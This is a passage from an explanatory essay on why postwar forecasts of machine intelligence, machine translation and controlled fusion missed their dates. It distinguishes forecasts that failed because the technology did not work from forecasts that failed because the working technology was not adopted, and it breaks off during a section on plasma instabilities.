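# Why Postwar Technology Forecasts Failed: Technology That Did Not Work and Technology That Was Not Adopted

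## Two ways a technology forecast can fail

A technology forecast is a prediction of what a technology will do and by when. In the decades after the Second World War, scientists, engineers and officials made many such forecasts, giving dates for thinking machines, electricity from nuclear fusion, fleets of nuclear merchant ships, routine supersonic travel and settlements in space. Most of those dates passed without the forecasts coming true. Some forecasts failed because the technology did not work. Nobody has yet built a working fusion power station, for example. Others failed because the technology worked but few customers adopted it. Supersonic airliners carried passengers for 27 years, but airlines bought hardly any of them.

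In this report, a *capability error* is a forecast that failed because the technology did not work by the predicted date. A *deployment error* is a forecast that failed because people did not adopt a working technology as widely or as soon as predicted. These are not standard terms. They apply to forecasts rather than technologies, so one forecast about a machine can be wrong while a more modest forecast about the same machine is right.

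### Demonstration, cost parity, adoption

A technology must pass three thresholds between idea and everyday use. The first is demonstration, when the technology performs the forecast function at all, whatever it costs. *Time for a Change* (Grubler 1997) uses nuclear power to separate the stages of technical change. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago produced a controlled chain reaction in 1942. The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began generating commercial electricity sixteen years later, by Grubler's dating, and by the 1990s more than a hundred reactors supplied about 20 per cent of American electricity. Which of these events counts as the demonstration depends on what the forecaster promised, since a controlled chain reaction was achieved in 1942 but nuclear power reached the grid much later.

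Cost parity is the point at which a technology does the job as cheaply and reliably as what it would replace. Kline and Rosenberg (1986), in *An Overview of Innovation*, treat technical success as necessary but far from sufficient for economic usefulness. A new product must either cost less than the available substitutes or outperform them at a price buyers can afford. Their example of a technology that had not reached this point was solar power. They judged that its costs would have to fall about tenfold before electricity generators adopted it widely.

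Adoption is regular use by the people or organisations the forecast was about, and economists call its spread through an economy diffusion. Price alone does not guarantee adoption. Thomas Edison's first invention could count votes in Congress almost instantly, but according to Kline and Rosenberg, several congressmen told him it was the last thing they wanted. Dockers' unions resisted shipping containers, even though containers needed only simple changes to ships and docks and cut labour costs heavily.

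Technologies usually cross the thresholds in this order, but the process is not strictly linear. Kline and Rosenberg's essay argues against the view that innovation moves smoothly from laboratory to market. Engineers keep cutting costs after a product reaches its first customers, and some customers, especially armed forces, buy long before the product reaches parity.

### Adding up the dates

The time between demonstration and adoption on the forecast scale is the *adoption lag*. It gives a simple identity:

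adoption date = demonstration date + adoption lag

The error in the forecast adoption date is therefore the error in the demonstration date plus the error in the lag. In an invented example, an engineer forecasts in 1960 that most orchards will use fruit-picking machines by 1980. She expects a working machine in 1970 and allows ten years for most growers to buy one. But no machine picks a tree clean until 1975, and most orchards don't have one until 2005.

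| | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1970 | 1975 | 5 years |
| Adoption lag | 10 years | 30 years | 20 years |
| Adoption | 1980 | 2005 | 25 years |

By the definitions above this is a deployment error, because in 1980 the picker worked and most growers did not use it. If the picker had first worked in 1985, it would be a capability error, even if she had misjudged the lag just as badly. The label depends only on whether the technology worked and was in use on the forecast's due date, while the sum includes both errors. The two errors can also cancel. If the picker had worked in 1962 and growers had taken eighteen years to adopt it, her forecast for 1980 would have been exactly right, with each part wrong by eight years. If a technology has not yet been demonstrated, we can calculate only a minimum for the first error, which rises every year, and we cannot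 measure the second.

Whether the engineer's ten years was a reasonable allowance depends on what counts as the demonstration. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, timed 13 energy and consumer technologies from invention, generally the first laboratory test of a prototype, to widespread use. They defined widespread use as 20 per cent of the technology's own peak, but acknowledged that 15 or 50 per cent would have been as defensible. The median time was 32 years, with a range from 20 for the liquid-crystal television to 69 for the car. The median was 18 years from invention to market introduction and also 18 years from market introduction to widespread use (medians of parts need not add up to the median of the whole). If the demonstration was a laboratory prototype, the adoption lag is the whole period from invention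 to widespread use, and ten years is shorter than any of the 13 cases. If the engineer meant a machine that growers could order from a catalogue, the lag starts at market introduction, and ten years is fast but has precedents, such as the video recorder, which took eight.

Even these figures probably make new technology seem to catch on faster than it does, because Gross and colleagues deliberately chose products that had succeeded. An invention that never catches on has no completed lag to include in the median.

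Economists comparing countries also find long lags. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies on average 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, a drop large enough to matter for forecasts made today. But these studies measure the time until a technology arrives in a country, which can be well before most people there use it. Fink and colleagues measure intensity of use separately, and find that it averages about half as high in developing economies as in advanced ones.

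### Multiplying the probabilities

Many forecasts are better put as odds than as dates. Since nobody can adopt a technology before it works, the probability of adoption by some year *t* splits into two factors:

P(adopted by *t*) = P(works by *t*) × P(adopted by *t*, given that it works by *t*)

Suppose a forecaster in 1960 gives the fruit picker a 90 per cent chance of working by 1980, and a 30 per cent chance of being in most orchards by then if it does work. The probability of adoption is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent. If a prototype removes all doubt that the picker will work, the probability rises only to 30 per cent. An expert who is certain that the machine will work, and therefore predicts that most orchards will have it by 1980, is still more likely to be wrong than right.

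Companies have long used versions of this formula on their own research. Fusfeld, in *TVP*, a guide to innovation metrics, multiplies the probability of technical success by that of commercial success. Mansfield (1996), in *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations Based on the Advanced Technology Program*, uses three factors: technical success, commercialisation given technical success, and economic success given commercialisation. Some of Mansfield's evidence suggests how much success can be lost after the technical work is done. Executives at 18 firms estimated that their share of economically successful projects would have risen by about half if marketing and production staff had exploited the results properly. The data date from the 1970s and concern projects inside firms, so they cannot give a value for the second factor in a forecast about a whole economy, but they make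 it hard to justify setting that factor at one.

People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a series will succeed. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which subjects could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times running, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 per cent red. Most preferred the second bet, although it had a 48 per cent chance of winning and the first had a 50 per cent chance. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the probability of a single step and adjusting too little for the number of steps. They give the development of a new product as an example of such a series. A technical expert asked whether a technology will be adopted could easily start from the probability that it will work, because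 that is the step he knows best.

The second factor also depends on when the technology first works. A picker that first works in 1962 and one that first works in 1979 both satisfy "works by 1980", but growers have eighteen years to buy the first before the forecast falls due and only one year to buy the second. A forecaster who expects success only just before the deadline should therefore lower the second factor sharply, using the lag figures above as a rough guide.

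### Smil's failed inventions

*Invention and Innovation* (2023), by the energy and environment scholar Vaclav Smil, draws a similar division from the history of technology. It sorts failed inventions into three classes. The first contains inventions that people welcomed and later regretted, which are leaded petrol, the insecticide DDT and chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants. The second contains airships, nuclear fission and supersonic flight, which were supposed to dominate their fields and did not. The third contains inventions still awaited, which are travel in vacuum tubes, cereals that fix their own nitrogen, and controlled nuclear fusion.

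Forecasts about the inventions that failed to dominate were mostly deployment errors. The machines worked but, according to the Kirkus Reviews summary, lost to cheaper and less dangerous alternatives. Forecasts that gave a date for the awaited inventions were capability errors if that date has passed. The regretted inventions fit neither label. Leaded petrol, for example, worked and was used by drivers everywhere, but people failed to foresee the harm.

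The match is good, with two qualifications. First, Smil's grouping does not settle why an invention failed to dominate. *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice* (2023), a review in American Affairs, argues that politics and alarmist reporting, as well as economics, held back airships, fission and supersonic flight. A forecast that fails because of regulation is as much a deployment error as one that fails because of economics, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to learn from the case. Second, Rao notes in *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism* (2023) that Smil himself expects historians to object to the term "failed technology", because success depends so much on social setting. Fission supports their objection, since Smil counts it among the disappointments while Gross and colleagues count French nuclear power among their 13 successes. Smil measures it against what its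 promoters expected, which tests the forecast, whereas Gross and colleagues measure it against its own later peak, which does not.

This framework builds on an older sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion. Grubler, like many writers, credits the sequence to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, traces it instead to American anthropologists of the 1920s, who were trying to settle a dispute over whether cultures invent their customs or borrow them. One of them, R. B. Dixon, wrote in 1928 that an invention nobody else takes up "remains merely a personal eccentricity". Economists took up similar sequences around 1950. Invention corresponds roughly to demonstration, and diffusion is the spread of adoption. Innovation, which for economists means the first commercial use, has no exact counterpart among the three thresholds,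 since a product can go on sale when it is far from cost parity and never reach it.

### What a capability error leaves open

A capability error shows that a technology did not work by the forecast date, not that it is impossible. Kline and Rosenberg separate two reasons why engineers cannot build something that customers would want. It may violate the laws of nature, as an engine above a certain efficiency would violate thermodynamics, or it may be beyond current materials and manufacturing. A missed date does not show which reason applies. In 1829 the artist William Heath drew a cartoon mocking the inventors of the day, whose absurdities included a vacuum tube running direct to Bengal. The American Affairs reviewer points out that nearly everything else in the picture, including aeroplanes and motor cars, existed within a hundred years. Someone checking the cartoon in 1850 would have found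 neither the aeroplane nor the tube in existence, and could not have told from that alone which would later be built.

The division is harder to apply when the problem is price. Some machines do what the forecaster promised, but at a cost that almost nobody will pay. Concorde is the obvious candidate, with fuel costs per passenger mile at least 15 times those of a Boeing 747 by Kline and Rosenberg's figures. Such a forecast can equally be called a deployment error, because the machine works and customers declined it, or a capability error, because the forecaster had an affordable machine in mind and engineers never produced one.

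The fruit picker shows how much the definition of "works" matters. Suppose the engineer had assumed that the machine would match the cost of hired pickers as soon as it worked, in 1970, but it reached cost parity only in 2000. If "works" means demonstration, her 25 years of error divide into 5 for capability and 20 for deployment, as before. If "works" means cost parity, the technology came 30 years late, and growers then adopted it in five years rather than the ten she had allowed. The total error is still 25 years, but the forecast now counts as a failure of capability rather than mainly one of deployment.

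## Machine intelligence, 1957 to 1973: programs that did not generalise

The founders of artificial intelligence (AI) gave dates by which machines would match or surpass the human mind, but no machine had done so by any of the dates before 2000. These forecasts were capability errors, because nobody knew how to build such machines. The same researchers also made narrower predictions about chess, mathematics, music and psychology, which did not all fail for the same reason.

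### The forecasts and their dates

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who had turned to computing, spoke to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The two had recently helped to write the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. Simon took the program as evidence that computers could soon handle ill-structured problems, which have no numerical goal or no known procedure for reaching it. He argued that most of an executive's decisions, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, are of this kind.

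He then made four predictions for the next ten years, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and one would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* gives a fuller wording of this last prediction, which also allows for theories in the form of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

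The mathematician I. J. Good went further in a series of forecasts found by Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. He added the condition "if it is done during the next 100 years", which he thought more likely than not. He expected that a good enough machine would design a better one, and that people could then hand all the problems of science to machines. In 1962 he predicted that this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

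Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast fell due in the 1990s. A much more extreme forecast often attributed to him comes from *Life* magazine, which in 1970 quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser shows that the article was unreliable in other ways. It misspelt the name of the robot it described, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and suggested that the robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

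Famous forecasters were not typical of the field. Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, 27 per cent chose 20 years or less, 32 per cent chose 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent chose more than 50 (the figures are rounded). The middle group is a little uncertain because, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the form apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years. When Grace reviewed the poll in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet failed. The 50 years ended in 2022, so the middle group's predictions have now failed too, but the largest group's have not. Most early papers on AI gave no date,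 and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to publish one.

### Simon's forecast of 1960

Simon's best-known prediction comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote that clause alone, but the full sentence begins with "Technologically". In the next sentence, which begins with "Economically", Simon says that people will keep the jobs in which they have the greatest comparative advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting customers face to face.

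*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) sets out the reasoning. Suppose a computer does arithmetic a thousand times faster than a book-keeper but takes dictation only a hundred times faster than a stenographer. An hour of computer time then replaces a thousand hours of book-keeping or a hundred hours of stenography. As long as computer time is scarce, a firm gains more by using it for arithmetic, so Simon expected the firm to employ relatively fewer book-keepers and more stenographers, even though the computer is faster at both jobs. He wrote that predicting that such machines will exist "says nothing of how we shall use them".

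Simon himself therefore separated capability from deployment. In the two-factor formula above, he thought carefully about the second factor but wrongly set the first close to one. He expected machines to duplicate the brain's problem-solving powers within about a decade, and to be able to take over every human function in an organisation in much less than 25 years. Neither had happened by 1985.

Langlois judges that the essay's picture of work has held up remarkably well, with machines taking the routine tasks and people moving into the flexible ones. Simon argued that people would keep the flexible jobs even though machines could do them. But in 1985 people kept many of those jobs because machines could not do them, so the outcome is a weak test of his economics.

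### Machine translation up to 1966

Machine translation had the demand and funding it needed for adoption, but not a working product. The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency all wanted to read Russian science and supported the research for about a decade. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM had shown a computer translating Russian sentences into clean English, such as "TNT is produced from coal".

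In 1964 the three agencies requested a review from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) of the National Academy of Sciences. ALPAC published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966). Its chapter *The Present State of Machine Translation* defines the task as turning foreign text into useful English without a human translator or editor. By that definition, the committee wrote, there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, the Georgetown project had needed human editors to make its output usable, and the edited version took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

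The committee printed the output of four systems on one Russian article about space biology. One system offered "onion/bow" for a vegetable, because the Russian word means both. Another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and a third turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The 1954 sentences read better than this output because they were simple or specially selected. In tests on physics papers, readers of raw machine output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

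A larger vocabulary would not have solved this problem. Michie gives an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. A translator working into a language with gendered pronouns has to know who "they" are, and can work that out only by knowing something about politics. Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had written in a 1964 paper that a program would have to understand what it was translating. He told the committee that nobody could judge whether automatic translation would pay until somebody had shown that it was possible.

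Even if machine translation had worked, it might not have been adopted. The committee found no pressing need for it. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

### Combinatorial explosion

Programs that did well on small problems often failed on slightly larger ones, because the number of possibilities to search multiplies at every step. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion, and Michie described it as the "natural enemy" of everyone in the field.

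In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for the magazine *Omni* (Stewart, 1994), Simon used chess to illustrate the size of a search. A player chooses from perhaps 20 moves, the opponent has 20 replies to each, and the player has 20 answers to each of those, which makes 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 positions. Looking *n* turns ahead means considering 20ⁿ positions. If the program can reject all but five moves at each turn, the number falls to 5ⁿ.

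| Turns ahead | Positions with 20 moves per turn | Positions with 5 moves per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 125 |
| 6 | 64 million | 15,625 |
| 12 | 4,096 trillion | 244 million |

A machine that checked a million chess positions a second would need 130 years to look twelve turns ahead if it considered 20 moves per turn, but about four minutes if it considered five. Rejecting bad moves early therefore helps far more than faster hardware, since at 20 moves per turn a computer 20 times as fast can look only one turn further ahead. *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997) puts the average after such pruning at four or five moves per turn for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that eventually beat the world champion.

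Much of the knowledge that programs used to reduce the number of possibilities was specific to one subject. DENDRAL, a program that identified organic molecules from laboratory measurements, outperformed trained chemists on some classes of compound. For one ether, the chemical formula allowed 11,428,365 structures. Rules for interpreting one kind of measurement cut these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left one. None of those rules would help a computer to play chess or translate Russian, so each new subject needed its own rules.

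People often avoid a long search by seeing a problem differently, but programs could not do this for themselves. Michie's example asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off. Trying arrangements one by one would take too long on a large board. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, the dominoes cannot cover the board, and no search is needed to show this. Michie wrote that a program able to invent such helpful representations was "yet to be devised", and that generalising from experience was the least understood part of intelligence.

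Robots met the same difficulty outside the laboratory's simplified worlds. Michie described an imaginary blind robot whose world had two places, "here" and "there", and three actions. Even for this toy problem, a program that reasoned by formal logic needed so many statements about what each action left unchanged that the deductions became unmanageable. He called going down to the tobacconist and back "much harder" than the task of the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon. A few equations described everything that mattered for the flight, but on the errand the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

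### Whether funding cuts caused the delay

AI research lost funding in this period. The US government cancelled its support for translation projects after the 1966 report, and Nelson, writing in *Science* in 1967, found only a few still running. The US defence research agency cut its spending on AI around 1973. In the same year, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical survey that led the British government to end support at all but two universities. Perhaps, then, the forecasts were reasonable and the sponsors gave up too soon.

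The funding cuts came too late to explain these failures. The ten years Simon had allowed for his predictions ended in 1967, well before the cuts of 1973, and machine translation had already received a decade of support when the committee reported. Michie, who ran an AI laboratory and had no motive to argue against its funding, called language "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". The translation committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, was a known sceptic who had argued with Minsky in public in 1961, but he does not appear to have wanted to close the field. He recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on basic research into computers and language, and Yngve, who was committed to the field, agreed with him about the state of the art.

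Funding later returned, but it did not produce the machine that had been forecast. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, mostly by selling expert systems, which apply the rules of one specialised trade. One that configured computer orders saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Expert systems worked and companies used them, but each was as narrow as DENDRAL.

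Simon blamed a shortage of effort rather than cuts. He told Stewart that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. More work would probably have produced a winning machine sooner, though the one that won in 1997 also benefited from forty years of hardware improvements.

Neural networks offer better support for the objection. These programs learn from examples by adjusting connections between many simple units, and today's leading AI systems are built from them. Research money for them almost disappeared after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what the simplest versions could not do. Steadier funding might have saved some years, but it could not have supplied the computing power. In 1963 the mathematician Claude Shannon noted that the largest simulated networks had a few thousand cells, compared with billions in the brain. Minsky had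 thought it just possible that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

### When the predictions came true

Simon never conceded much about his four predictions of 1957, although they did worse against their original wording than he claimed. He told Stewart that all of them except chess had come true within the ten years, and that chess was late only "by a factor of four". In emails with Rapaport (1998), headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called the four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again.

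| Prediction for 1967 | Date met | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | 1997 | Capability |
| Important new theorem | 1996 on a loose reading, 2026 on a strict one | Capability |
| Music that critics value | About 1997, with room for dispute | Capability |
| Most psychological theories as programs | Never in full; the general idea spread from the late 1970s | Mainly deployment |

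Chess is the clearest case. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had originally forecast. In 1994, Simon revised his estimate from 10 years to 40, which turned out to be exactly right.

Simon later remembered his theorem prediction as easier than it was. In 1957 he had said that a computer would discover and prove a new theorem, but in 1994 he recalled saying that it would prove a significant one. The Logic Theorist worked on theorems from a book that was already decades old. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but mathematicians had supplied the statement and its importance is arguable. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart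 (The Decoder, "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...", May 2026). Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. This result meets even the 1957 wording, because Erdős had expected the opposite answer and the model therefore found the theorem as well as the proof.

As evidence for his music prediction, Simon said he had played computer compositions to several professional musicians without identifying the pieces, and that they found them aesthetically interesting. But in the 1957 talk he had already reported the same verdict, from "a competent judge", on music by a computer at the University of Illinois. By that standard, the prediction had come true before he made it. A better candidate for when it came true is a 1997 concert at the University of Oregon, where the audience took a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach. This date is less certain than the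 one for chess because the audience was not a panel of critics.

Simon's prediction about psychology was his only one about the habits of a profession. Programs that simulated some kinds of human problem solving existed by the end of the 1950s, but few psychologists used them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that even Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which was sympathetic to the idea, was running no simulations of thought as late as 1969. Its computer ran for 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, and 56 of those hours were spent on debugging and maintenance. The idea of the mind as a computer spread only when personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon accepted this explanation. The prediction failed mainly because psychologists did not adopt the programs, though unreliable computers were part of the reason.

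The forecasts of general intelligence are taking the longest to come true. In late 2026 AI systems translate scientific papers fluently, write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. They cannot yet do everything that Simon and Good described. "'It's Soon'" (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities in two to three years. The early forecasters were wrong about the timing by decades, but what they forecast was not impossible.

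Some of their critics were too pessimistic. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition, which computers cannot have. Muehlhauser judges that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in a 1965 report, was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, but Dreyfus often wrote as if their limits applied to digital computers in general. Shannon came closer than either when he suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, one whose "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". This describes a neural network fairly well, and Shannon warned that such a computer might be very hard to invent.

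## Controlled fusion: a power source that has not yet delivered power

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. Scientists have forecast fusion power stations since the 1950s, and nobody has yet built one. The forecasts whose dates have passed are therefore mostly capability errors, like the early forecasts of general machine intelligence. But fusion's supporters have a stronger defence than the founders of AI had, because the most detailed fusion forecast depended on a stated level of funding that the US government never provided.

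### Bhabha's forecast and the ZETA announcement

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He predicted, in remarks reprinted by the Indian think tank Gateway House, that someone would find a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner within the next two decades". TIME's *The Atomic Future*, a report from the conference, took this to mean useful electric power by 1975. Some scientists there thought Bhabha highly optimistic, but he insisted he was being conservative. He replied "Twenty minus two" when a journalist at the next conference asked how long he now expected the work to take, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

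Bhabha admitted that the technological problems were formidable, but argued that nothing in basic science showed controlled fusion to be impossible. That justified trying, but it did not justify expecting success in twenty years. The example of nuclear fission probably influenced his date. In Inside Science's *Fusion in the Early Years* (2017), Dennis Whyte of MIT explains that fission had gone quickly from the laboratory to submarines and small reactors, and people expected fusion to do the same. The comparison was misleading. A neutron has no electric charge and enters a uranium nucleus easily, so Fermi's reactor of 1942 needed no heating. The nuclei in fusion fuel are positively charged and repel each other, so they join only when they collide at very high speed, which in practice requires fuel hotter than the centre of the Sun.

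In January 1958 Britain's Harwell laboratory announced that it had probably achieved fusion. Its machine, ZETA, passed a large current through a ring of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and produced neutrons, which deuterium gives off when it fuses. *Sixty years ago*, a history by ITER, the international fusion project in France, describes how 400 reporters pressed the laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, until he said he was "90 percent certain" that the neutrons came from fusion. The *Daily Sketch* announced "A Sun of our own!"

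Harwell withdrew the claim in May. In a uniformly hot gas, nuclei collide from all directions, so neutrons come out with the same range of energies on every side. Basil Rose, a Harwell physicist, found that the energy of ZETA's neutrons depended on their direction relative to the current. Instabilities in the gas had created electric fields that accelerated a small number of nuclei into the others. Some of these fused, but this method cannot produce useful power because most fast nuclei slow down in the surrounding gas before they collide squarely enough to fuse.

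British researchers already knew that detecting neutrons did not prove fusion had occurred. *Fusion Research in the UK 1945* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993) describes a 1949 experiment at Liverpool that detected a few neutrons after 100 sparks in deuterium. The experimenters then tried 100 sparks in ordinary hydrogen, which should have produced none, and detected just as many, so the neutrons were only background radiation. This check would not have exposed the mistake at ZETA, where the neutrons did come from deuterium. R. S. Pease, a later director of Britain's fusion laboratory, writes in the book's foreword that at ZETA "the excitement of the research overrode the judgement of the commanders".

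Even if Harwell had been right, a power station would have been a long way off. ITER's *Back to the future* gives the temperature announced for ZETA as five million degrees, about a tenth of the minimum for a self-heating reactor using the fuel that is easiest to fuse.

### The Lawson criterion

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and tritium, a heavier and radioactive form. When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, they produce a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy and a neutron with 14.1 million. At the temperatures required, the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons. Magnetic fields can hold the charged helium nucleus, which passes its energy to the plasma. The uncharged neutron escapes with about 80 per cent of the energy released, which a power station would collect as heat.

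In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at Harwell, worked out what a useful reactor would need. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend his calculation. A plasma keeps itself hot, or ignites, if heating by helium nuclei at least matches the heat that leaks out plus the energy lost as radiation:

¼*n*²*RE* ≥ 3*nT*/τ + *Cn*²√*T*

Here *n* is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, *T* is the temperature, and *E* is the energy of the helium nucleus. *R* measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature, and *C* is a constant. The energy confinement time, τ, is the time in which the plasma would lose its heat through leakage. Dividing by *n*² and rearranging gives the Lawson criterion for ignition:

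*n*τ ≥ 3*T* / (¼*RE* − *C*√*T*)

Below about 50 million degrees, the denominator of this fraction is negative. The plasma then radiates energy faster than fusion replaces it, so no density or confinement time can make it ignite.

Multiplying both sides by *T* gives the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. Physicists measure the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV); one keV is about 11.6 million degrees. The triple product needed for ignition is lowest at 14 keV, or about 160 million degrees, where it is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV s/m³. A triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰, about a sixth as much, is enough for fusion power to equal the heating power that the plasma absorbs.

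There are two main ways to reach these figures. Magnetic machines hold a thin plasma for a long time. At 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, which is about 250,000 times thinner than air, a plasma at 14 keV must keep its heat for about two seconds to ignite. Laser machines compress a tiny fuel capsule to a very high density, and the fuel burns in less than a billionth of a second before flying apart.

The triple product is a convenient summary, but a high value does not guarantee fusion energy. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, give the example of MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories. Its triple product passed 10²¹, but its fuel was at only 2.6 keV, too cold for much fusion.

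### Three meanings of gain

Announcements that a machine has produced "net energy" usually refer to scientific gain, which is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the plasma or capsule. It leaves out the electricity that the heating equipment wastes and the heat lost in generating electricity. The gain of a whole plant, which Wurzel and Hsu call engineering gain, includes both. It is the electricity sent to the grid divided by the electricity the plant uses to run itself:

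engineering gain = *ab*(*Q* + 1) − 1

*Q* is the scientific gain, *a* is the share of the plant's heat converted to electricity, and *b* is the share of the electricity fed back into the plant that reaches the plasma as heat. A plant has electricity to sell only if the result is above zero. Lawson assumed that *a* was one third and ignored heating losses, so he concluded that a plant would break even at a scientific gain of 2.

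More realistic assumptions raise the target. Suppose a plant turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity, and its heating system delivers half the electricity it draws to the plasma. To put 50 megawatts (MW) into the plasma, the system must draw 100 MW.

| Scientific gain | Fusion power (MW) | Electricity generated (MW) | Left to sell (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | −60 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
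| 10 | 500 | 220 | 120 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 420 | 320 |

Magnets, pumps and cooling would use some of the remaining energy. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power needs a scientific gain of at least about 20 from magnetic machines, and about 100 from laser machines, which deliver much less of their energy to the fuel.

A plant that sells electricity must also run for months at a time, make its own tritium from lithium, and withstand constant neutron bombardment. In *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history for the US Congress, Rowberg (2000) expected this engineering to be as difficult as the underlying science.

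### Instabilities and turbulence

Lawson calculated how well a plasma must hold its heat, but not how to make it do so. In 1946 the British physicist George Paget Thomson suggested that deuterium in a magnetised ring could reach 100 keV within a few minutes. Hendry and Lawson judge that the theory in one of Thomson's later papers was too simple to describe how plasmas behave. They write that real plasmas were so poorly understood in the early 1950s that theorists could give experimenters little help.

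Many early machines, including ZETA, relied on the pinch effect, in which a current through the plasma creates a magnetic field that squeezes it away from the walls. But a pinched plasma is unstable. If the column bends slightly, the field becomes stronger on the inside of the bend and pushes the column further out, until the plasma hits the wall. In 1953 a new pulsed power supply at Harwell produced much better discharges than before, lasting up to 100 microseconds. A plasma at the density in the example above would need to hold its heat 20,000 times longer.

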